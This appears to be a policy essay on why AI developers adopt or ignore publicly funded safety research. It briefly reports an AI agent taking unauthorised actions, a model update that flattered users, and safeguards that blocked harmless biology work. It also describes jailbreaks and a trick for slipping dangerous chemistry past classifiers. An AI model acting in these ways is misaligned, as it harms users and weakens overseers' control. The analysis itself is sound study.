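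AI is an exception, because its leading companies still do much early-stage research. Company researchers wrote 10% of the papers at one of the main machine-learning conferences in 2004 and 30% in 2016. Developers can probably understand and use almost anything a university publishes about language models. They may be slower to use ideas from economics or control engineering, which some public AI safety programmes now fund. For example, if an economist works out what an AI system ought to forget, a developer needs someone on staff who knows enough economics to recognise that the result is relevant.

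Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity also includes applying knowledge to commercial ends. A developer may understand a safety finding perfectly well but have no commercial use for it, and greater absorptive capacity will not change that.

Bush wanted research results to be open so that anyone could apply them, but openness can also reduce what each company gains from applying them. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, in *First-Mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science*, found that companies gained little on average from using public science, especially in crowded technical fields. The first company to use a finding gained more, partly because it could get a broader patent, and companies that did research themselves were more likely to be first.

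### What medical grants do for private patents

Some of the best evidence that public research contributes to private industry comes from medicine. The effect is hard to measure because governments and companies both tend to invest in promising subjects, so patents might follow grants even if the grants achieved nothing.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this by using a rigid funding rule at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of specialists score the applications in their scientific field. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then ranks the applications assigned to it and funds them in order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so which ones get funded is largely luck.

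If ten applications on cell signalling in cancer fall close to the cutoff, five should succeed on average. If seven do, the subject has received two extra grants, worth about $3.2 million at the average size, for reasons unrelated to its promise. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for thousands of combinations of disease, scientific field and year between 1980 and 2005. They then counted the later patents of drug and biotechnology companies, including patents in the same area that cited no NIH-funded paper.

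An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private patents, or one patent for every two or three grants. The margin of error is wide, from roughly zero to a little over five patents. A simpler comparison of the same research areas over time gave 3.2 patents with a much narrower margin, but it does less to rule out the possibility that promising subjects attract both grants and patents. Public grants did not seem to displace private work, since total patenting in an area rose at least as much as patents citing NIH-funded papers.

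About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. This supports Bush's view that nobody can foresee where a result will be useful. An evaluation of a safety programme could therefore miss half the benefit if it counts only the uses the funder had in mind.

A safety funder should be more careful about the main result. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents because drug companies profit from research mainly through them, so the study measured how often companies used findings that could make money. Their method could not detect a finding that would have protected the public but that every company ignored.

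### Published ideas and trained people

Arora and colleagues asked what companies use from university research. They followed 3,372 publicly traded American companies from 1986 to 2015 and measured three things that universities supply: published ideas, inventions and trained people. They counted papers in the fields where a company's scientists published, and university patents in the technologies where the company held patents. To measure the supply of trained people, they used a language-processing program to find doctoral dissertations that resembled the company's patents.

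One of those dissertations shows why they wanted to separate people from ideas. Arifur Rahman finished a doctorate at MIT in December 2000 on the wiring inside computer chips. The program matched it to 15 patents granted to the chip company Lattice around that time, none of which cited it. Lattice hired Rahman in 2001, and he later produced patents for the company. Citations alone would not have revealed the connection at first.

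Arora and colleagues used the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set agencies' budgets to separate cause from coincidence. This make-up affects how much each agency spends on research, for reasons unrelated to which science is promising. Companies whose fields depend heavily on a particular agency are more exposed to these changes in spending.

Published ideas alone had little or no effect on the companies' research, but trained people had a large effect. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ) in relevant dissertations raised a company's patents by about 53% and its scientific papers by about 22%. The same increase in relevant university patents reduced the company's own patents by about 51% and its papers by about 33%. It also reduced profits, which suggests that university inventions mostly reached the market through start-ups that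 competed with established firms.

These percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because a standard deviation is a very large change here. An increase of that size would give the average company two and a half times its supply of relevant dissertations, or nearly three times its supply of relevant university patents. No realistic safety programme would increase a large developer's supply that much, though one might in a subject as small as interpretability.

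*Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes a similar point with the example of Thomas Keller, who published the recipes from his famous restaurant, the French Laundry, without putting himself out of business. The post argues that ideas are in people's heads, and "if you don't move the heads, often the ideas don't move either".

This is probably too strong for AI, since OpenAI got the transformer from a paper Google published. Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026) reports that Management Science has accepted a revised version of the Arora study, with a more qualified summary. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* still finds that university papers have little immediate effect on average, but that they matter more in the life sciences and for companies near the technological frontier. The leading AI developers are about as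 near that frontier as a company can be. The larger effect in the life sciences also helps reconcile the study with the NIH results.

Funders of safety research therefore have reason to pay for doctoral students as well as papers. A developer may never read a thesis on detecting deception in language models, but it may well hire the person who wrote it. Training researchers gives companies the ability to use safety research but not a reason to, and the employer decides what a new recruit works on. Someone who learned to look inside models to detect lying can use the same skills to make a coding assistant faster.

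Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari (2026) conclude in *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* that researchers have shown that academic research matters economically on average, but so far know less about what makes it succeed or fail in different settings. The average is a poor guide to AI safety because AI safety is an unusual setting.

### Did anyone believe in the linear model?

People have rejected the linear model for decades. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote in a 1991 paper, "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). In CSPO's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1995), the record of a conference on Bush's report, William Spencer, the head of the semiconductor consortium Sematech, calls it "no longer valid". In 2026 Kratsios told the President that it "no longer holds".

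In *The Linear Model Did Not Exist* (2004), the historian David Edgerton argued that later scholars had put the linear model together largely to attack it. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, he observed that no academic would defend the model, although popular histories still assume that pure research leads to innovation and then to economic growth.

Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, found that several groups built the linear model gradually. Scientists linked basic research to applied research, business schools added development, and economists added production and the spread of new products. He thought official statistics were a main reason the model survived. Governments collect separate figures for basic research, applied research, and development, and officials then think in those categories. Bush had also used such figures.

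Some people did state the model outright. Issues in Science and Technology's *The End of the Line* describes how American engineering societies promoted it in the 1920s and 1930s, well before Bush. The NSF's second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, described basic research, applied research and development as a sequence in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". The NSF had an obvious reason to say this, since it was a new agency that paid for basic research and needed money from Congress.

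Margherita Balconi and two other economists defended part of the idea in *In defence of the linear model* (2010), arguing that many critics had attacked a loose version of it. Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that practical progress depends, in the long run, on basic research. This is often true, and Bush plainly believed it. The second is that if government pays for basic research, practical uses will follow without further help. Bush believed this of ordinary industry but not of weapons or penicillin. A safety funder can accept the first claim and still doubt that companies will use the results in their products.

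### The White House and the "passive model"

Kratsios says that for decades American policy assumed government only had to fund basic research, protect intellectual property and keep markets open, and technological strength would follow on its own. He calls this the "passive model" and says it has failed.

His account of discovery is also less tidy than the old sequence. Engineers run into scientific questions, new science makes new engineering possible, and researchers carry techniques back and forth between universities and companies. He mentions Stokes's work on research that seeks both understanding and use. He points out that companies now do a good deal of basic research themselves, such as the work that produced the transformer.

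The charge of passivity is historically overstated, at least in computing, where the federal government was a very active customer. Spencer told the 1995 conference that SAGE, a computer system for air defence, brought IBM more than half a billion dollars in the mid-1950s, when IBM was itself about a half-billion-dollar company. As late as the mid-1960s, the government was paying for 35% of IBM's research and development.

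The bigger difficulty in applying Kratsios's diagnosis to AI safety is that his complaint is about who benefited from research, rather than whether anyone used it. His examples are flat-panel displays, lithium-ion batteries and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Americans did much of the early research, and companies in Asia and Europe eagerly took it up and built the industries. Customers got the products, but Kratsios objects that foreigners got the factories, the profits and the know-how.

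A safety result that no developer uses is a different kind of failure from research that benefits rivals, and keeping it in the United States would not help. If a Chinese company adopts an American method for stopping its AI agents from breaking into other people's computers, Americans are safer. Kratsios has good reason to mind when rivals use American battery research, but he should be pleased when they use American safety research. The exception is safety research that also makes models more capable, which a rival could use to catch up.

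### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback is the great success of AI safety research, judged by how widely companies use it. It builds partly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton did much of the early work on reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts, with public money from the Air Force and the NSF. But someone still has to specify the reward, and nobody can write a formula for most of what people want.

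In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips showing a program's behaviour. They assumed that each clip had an unknown reward, *a* for one and *b* for the other, and that a person would prefer the clip with reward *a* with probability

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

The researchers fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of clips, then used it to guide the program's training. If the model scored one clip one point higher than another, people should choose the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. OpenAI, then a nonprofit funded by donations, did the work jointly with DeepMind, which Google had bought three years earlier.

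The backflip had no obvious commercial use. The method's commercial value became clear in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), in which Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors, to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default for its customers in January 2022, four and a half years after the backflips, and released ChatGPT that November.

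This history partly fits Bush's model, since the researchers in 2017 were not designing a chatbot. But a company that had helped invent the method also used it, so the result did not have to pass from a university to industry. This is consistent with a wider pattern in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021), which studied 800,000 company papers and found that firms do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it.

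The part of the safety work that OpenAI took up most fully was training models to be helpful to users. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, during training, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. InstructGPT gave fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when a prompt asked it to be respectful, but its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt asked for something toxic, because it was better at following instructions. OpenAI and other developers later trained models to refuse many such requests, but the method had already proved useful for making a product people liked.

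Developers still train models on preferences, though those preferences now often come from a model rather than a person. Much of the models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes instead from rewarding answers that a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, relied mainly on such checks to train reasoning in its 2025 model R1, and used preference training towards the end to make the model helpful and harmless.

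Researchers at Stanford University made one important improvement to the method. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that developers could skip the separate reward model and adjust a language model directly on the pairs of answers. Stanford and the US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the work. The French company Mistral used the new technique in a model it released about seven months later, and Meta used it for Llama 3 the following year. Bush's sequence worked almost perfectly here, and quickly, because the finding made training simpler and cheaper for companies.

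### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is older than most AI safety research. It began as a way to protect people whose details are in a database, but developers can also use it to stop a model from revealing what it learned about individuals in training. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Dwork and McSherry worked for Microsoft, and Nissim and Smith worked for Israeli research institutions.

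Differential privacy adds enough randomness that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's data was included. Formally, a method is differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of any result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

An old survey method shows how this works. A surveyor asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, and each person tosses a coin in secret before answering. Those who get heads tell the truth. The others toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated says "yes" three-quarters of the time and someone who hasn't says it a quarter of the time, so the ratio is three and ε is about 1.1. No single answer proves whether that person cheated, but the surveyor can still estimate how many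 people did.

In 2008, just two years after the paper, the US Census Bureau applied a version of the idea to an online map of where people live and work. Google began using a version in its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple followed on its phones in 2016. Microsoft, which had paid two of the inventors, described its own use in Windows only in 2017. The companies gained data, such as which settings malicious software was changing or which new words people were typing, without collecting a record that might embarrass them if it leaked.

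Companies can also adopt the name "differential privacy" but only some of the protection. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined Apple's code for its desktop computers. They found that each item a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but the total could reach 16 in a day. An ε of 16 allows a ratio of almost nine million, so the formal guarantee gives very little protection. Apple disputed the analysis.

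Differential privacy has much greater drawbacks for training a large model than for collecting statistics, because the added randomness makes the model worse. Google has used it to train the small models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard. In 2025 the company also released VaultGemma, a research model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start. Google's researchers said VaultGemma was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, so a developer could hardly sell a main chatbot trained with differential privacy.

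### An attack from Carnegie Mellon

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published jailbreak strings developed largely at Carnegie Mellon University. The NSF and several parts of the Defense Department supported the research, and a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, provided computing power. The researchers told the AI developers before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic quickly blocked the strings in the paper, but they could not block the method, which could produce as many new strings as anyone wanted.

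More lasting use came through people and a company, much as Arora and colleagues would predict. Andy Zou and two Carnegie Mellon professors, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models and sells protection for them. In August 2024 OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board, where he went on to chair the safety committee. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported the model's results on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an AI agent will obey them.

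The process took about two years and four months, and by the end the research had a commercial use. A business will not let an agent read its email if a stranger can take control of the agent with a hidden sentence. Anthropic advertised its model's resistance to this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as a reason to buy the model.

### Does uptake follow product value?

In all these cases, companies used safety research most readily when it made a product better, cheaper or easier to sell. But it is easy to find a commercial motive for anything a company has already done, and a list of successes leaves out useful results that companies ignored. Comparing different uses of the same result is a fairer test of whether commercial value matters, because the quality of the science stays the same.

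Companies adopted differential privacy where it let them gather data they wanted, and used it much more sparingly where it would have weakened a model. The use of human feedback mostly fits the same pattern. OpenAI first used it to make models more helpful. Training models to refuse dangerous requests became prominent later, when the products had millions of users and a scandal would have been expensive.

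The Census Bureau is an exception, since it sells nothing. It added randomness to the results of the 2020 census, despite complaints from many researchers, because the law requires it to keep people's answers confidential and its own staff had shown that the older methods no longer did so reliably. A legal duty can evidently replace product value as a reason to use research, at least for a government agency.

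Another counterexample is developers' use of the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. SecureBio, a nonprofit that depends largely on philanthropy, helped to write it. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. No customer wanted this test, and a high score is bad for a developer because it suggests that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Yet OpenAI was already using SecureBio's virology questions before the paper appeared, and Anthropic used the test on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

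The test was cheap to run, which helps explain this. Both companies had also published policies promising stronger safeguards once a model became dangerous enough, so they needed a way to tell when that happened. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that point, so it switched on filters for questions about biological and similar weapons. The filters use computing power, sometimes block harmless questions, and don't benefit ordinary customers.

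However, Anthropic had developed those filters itself. It is much harder to find a costly safeguard that came from publicly funded research and that a developer adopted without a commercial or legal reason. One reason may be that developers seldom say whose ideas they have used in training. Even the virology test and the filters depended on the companies' voluntary promises, which a company can rewrite when keeping them becomes expensive.

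## When the developer pays and others benefit

Bush expected companies to apply research because doing so would be profitable. Let *b* be what a developer gains in a year from using a safety result, such as from a better product or fewer scandals. Let *c* be the total cost of adopting it, including computing power, delays, refused requests and lost sales. Let *e* be the yearly benefit to everyone else, which economists call an externality because those people took no part in the decision. The developer adopts the result when *b* is greater than *c*, and society gains when *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *e*, society would gain from adoption, but no company has a commercial reason to use the result, even though anyone can read it for free.

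Public money can pay for the research that Nelson's companies neglected, but it leaves the cost of using the result with the developer.

### An invented safeguard

The figures in this example are invented. University researchers publish a design for a filter against dangerous requests. A developer that used it would spend $10 million a year on extra computing. The filter sometimes blocks harmless questions, so the developer would also lose $30 million a year in profit as customers switched to rivals without it. The developer would gain $15 million a year from fewer scandals, and other people would be spared $300 million a year of harm. Adopting the filter would therefore cost the developer $25 million a year on balance, although society would gain $275 million. Society's gain is probably larger than this, since rivals would profit from the sales the developer loses.

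If every rival had to use the same filter, developers would not lose sales because customers could not switch to an unfiltered product. Each developer would pay $10 million and gain $15 million, for a net gain of $5 million. Companies that would each refuse to adopt the filter alone would therefore be better off if all of them adopted it. In practice, some customers might still switch to a foreign competitor or a free open-weight model without the filter.

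Research can also change the developer's decision. Suppose it finds a way for the filter to block far fewer harmless questions, so that lost sales fall to $3 million. The filter now costs $13 million, which leaves the developer with a net gain of $2 million, so it adopts the filter unprompted. Research that saves the developer $27 million a year has then given other people protection worth $300 million a year. A public funder who wants companies to use safety results therefore has good reason to pay for cheaper and less intrusive safeguards, as well as stronger ones. Companies will then have a commercial incentive to put the research to use, as Bush expected.

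### What a real filter costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, which filter out help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power. In the research paper of the same name, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that an improved version needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

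A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version of the filter that was stronger and used less computing power. The older design judged questions and answers separately, so an attacker could have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and produce an answer that looked innocent on its own. A classifier that read the question and answer together caught more of these tricks but used 50% more computing power. The researchers then screened exchanges with a classifier that needed little computing power, and passed only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

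The largest reduction in computation came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe multiplies the numbers in the model's internal activity by weights and adds up the results to score how dangerous the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for a closer look.

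| Design of the filter | Computing used (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer judged separately | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

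Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as its Claude Opus 4 model. A developer that spent $1 billion a year running such a model would have paid $237 million for the 2025 filter and would pay about $10 million for the new one. The company also advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this comparison overstates the improvement from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with a stricter limit on refusals, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The figure for weaknesses in the final system is uncertain too, because it is based on only one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

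The probe is a good example of basic research making a safety measure cheaper to adopt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who used probes to understand what the layers of a neural network had learned, not to build a cheap filter for weapons-related content. But only those running a model can attach a probe to it. A company that releases an open-weight model can't rely on this kind of filter, because people who run their own copies can leave it out.

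### When the model becomes more capable

Research does not permanently reduce the burden of adopting safeguards, because a more capable model may need a broader filter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that handed certain requests to a weaker model. It said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This looks like a much heavier burden than the 0.05% in the earlier trial, although that figure measured individual requests rather than sessions.

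Biologists bore a large share of the burden of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August, after several weeks of rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

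Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that most of the newly permitted questions had fallen within a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but did not say how many the classifier missed. The change may therefore have come from research that made the safeguard less restrictive without weakening it, or partly from a decision to accept more risk, and customers can't easily tell which. Fable 5 was still not usable for professional drug development after the change.

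The broad filter also helped Anthropic commercially, because the company says it would otherwise have held the model back for weeks or months. With the filter, it could start selling to programmers and everyone else. By November the company had found another way to reduce the lost sales. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model under two names: Fable, which is open to everyone behind strong filters, and Mythos, which is available to organisations Anthropic has vetted. This means a pharmaceutical company that passes the checks can buy what the filter would have blocked.

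Some restrictions protect the developer's own market. Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits on using it to develop competing AI models, and did not show users when the limits applied. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. There may be good safety reasons to slow such work, but Anthropic would have had a reason to restrict its competitors anyway.

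### A model of a race

Competition can make a developer give up precautions it would otherwise take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

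A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* measures hostility. If *h* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *h* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *sh* to it, so it gains ε*sh*/µ. It also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety while the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop at

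*s* = µ/(*hn*),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *hn*. More rivals and more hostility therefore make disaster likelier. A larger µ makes it less likely, because skipping precautions then matters less than being good at building AI.

The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when µ is 1. At that value, a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

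| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *h* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *h* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, *h* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *h* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by *h*, so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. This result isn't an argument against publishing safety tests, because the model does not cover uncertainty about how careful the other teams are.

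These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, but real developers release new AI systems every few months, and several developers make money at once. A company that releases a faulty system can often withdraw it, and its rivals can learn from the mistake. The model also assumes that safety only slows progress. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, pointed out that an AI system may need to be safe in some respects to be effective, and suggested adding a government regulator. Armstrong and colleagues themselves list other refinements, such as letting hostility vary between teams.

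The model may be too optimistic in one respect. Its teams compete for a prize and treat a disaster as winning nothing, so the model leaves out harm to bystanders. Including that harm would not change what the teams do, but it would make the outcome worse for society. In the model, competition can therefore erode safety even without this externality.

### When rivals could cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated this problem as one of cooperation and identified five conditions that make companies more likely to act responsibly together. Suppose two developers of equal size can both use the invented filter, and all the sales one loses go to the other.

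| | The rival adopts | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adopts | gains $5 million | loses $25 million |
| The developer does not | gains $30 million | gains nothing |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $25 million better off without the filter. Both companies reason this way, so neither adopts it, although both would prefer the outcome in the top left-hand corner, where both adopt it. Trust, one of the five conditions, can't solve this by itself, because a developer certain that its rival will adopt the filter still does better without it.

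The payoffs have to change too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call one such change "low advantage", meaning that a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival. If customers disliked the only company without a filter, so that it gained $4 million instead of $30 million, a developer would do better to adopt the filter if its rival did. It would still need to be about 96% sure that its rival would adopt, because it would lose $25 million by adopting alone. Another change, "low exposure", means that a company loses little by being careful alone. If that loss also fell to $1 million, the developer would need to be only a little more than 50% sure.

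The other two conditions are "shared upside", a larger benefit when everybody is careful, and "shared downside", a worse result when nobody is, such as strict regulation of the whole industry after an accident. The three researchers thought companies sometimes misjudge these payoffs, for instance by worrying too much about their position relative to rivals or overestimating how much their interests conflict. Correcting such mistakes takes few resources, but it won't help when companies already understand their interests correctly.

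### What developers have kept, weakened and dropped

Some costly safety measures have survived competition since 2025. Anthropic has kept the weapons filters it switched on for Claude Opus 4, and they now cover more capable models. In July 2025 OpenAI put comparable safeguards on ChatGPT agent, including a filter that is cheap to run and flags biology questions for closer inspection. No law had required either company to start. Because both bear similar costs, each loses fewer customers to the other.

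Voluntary promises have held up less well. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk. OpenAI was in effect saying that the cost of adopting safeguards depends on whether its rivals adopt them too. The same month, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that some people testing OpenAI's models had only days for work that had previously taken months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

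In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. A report summarised by Fudan University likewise argues that a single laboratory that paused would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The argument is reasonable, but any developer can use it to justify skipping almost any expensive precaution.

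Developers have nevertheless paused work after something went wrong. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause. Government pressure has also worked quickly. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models had returned after American export controls. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted the controls.

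This evidence is too patchy to say whether developers are becoming more or less careful overall. Outsiders notice when companies change their announced safeguards or written policies, but not when a company quietly rejects a safeguard as too expensive.

### Lawsuits, customers and staff

Critics of the argument can fairly say that $15 million is too low a figure for the hypothetical developer's gain from its filter. Legal liability alone might make adoption worthwhile. The filter prevents $300 million of harm, and the developer needs just over $25 million more to justify adopting it, so it would adopt if it expected to pay for a little more than 8% of that harm, which doesn't require very reliable courts.

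Lawsuits do seem to change companies' behavior when the victims are identifiable users. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them in November 2025, after families sued over the deaths of teenagers. Legislators and regulators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Liability is a weaker incentive when nobody can trace an injury to a particular model, or when the damage would exceed everything the company owns. A developer worth $500 billion can't pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe, so liability gives it no financial reason to avoid the other $4.5 trillion in damage.

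Concern for its reputation can lead a company to give up something its users like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had seemed to like in small trials, although some expert testers had felt that something was wrong. The update flattered people so heavily that it became a public joke, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. But a company is embarrassed only by faults that people notice, and a weak filter against biological weapons attracts little attention until somebody gets past it.

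Business customers are more demanding than the public and often test what they buy. They will pay for an agent that resists prompt injection or doesn't delete files. They have less reason to want a weapons filter, which may block answers that would be useful to a hospital or drug company.

Pressure from staff may be the most powerful of these forces, because developers compete hard for researchers. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a recruit chooses the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "race to the top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

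Amodei has a stake in the claim and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. It probably works best for practices that recruits care about and can see from outside. Employees of a successful developer often own shares in it, which gives them some reason to dislike expensive precautions. Those who object most strongly to the developer's conduct may leave, which ends their influence from within. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and one former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

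In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported the complaint that they were asking the government to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. The example of the hypothetical filter suggests a more charitable reading, since a company that would lose $25 million by acting alone but gain $5 million if every company acted can sincerely ask for a rule and still refuse to go first.

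### Leaders who accept the cost

Some executives do act on safety before their competitors. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. ChatGPT came out about four months before Anthropic opened Claude to customers, and it became the best-known chatbot in the world. Nobody knows how much of that success an earlier Claude would have won, but the delay was clearly a large commercial risk.

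On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares started trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would use the time to make its models harder to steal and improve their alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens. Because engineers are scarce, transferring them is a real sacrifice for the company and harder to fake than a promise.

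The shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. A simple version of the adoption condition would predict a fall, since the company had just announced that it would give up time and staff. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or expected a more careful company to earn more in the long run. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. One morning's trading can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that executives can sometimes be more cautious than they think shareholders will allow.

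Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much delay a willing leading developer will accept alone. He wants every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of that time. Two months earlier, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had argued that coordinated slowing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

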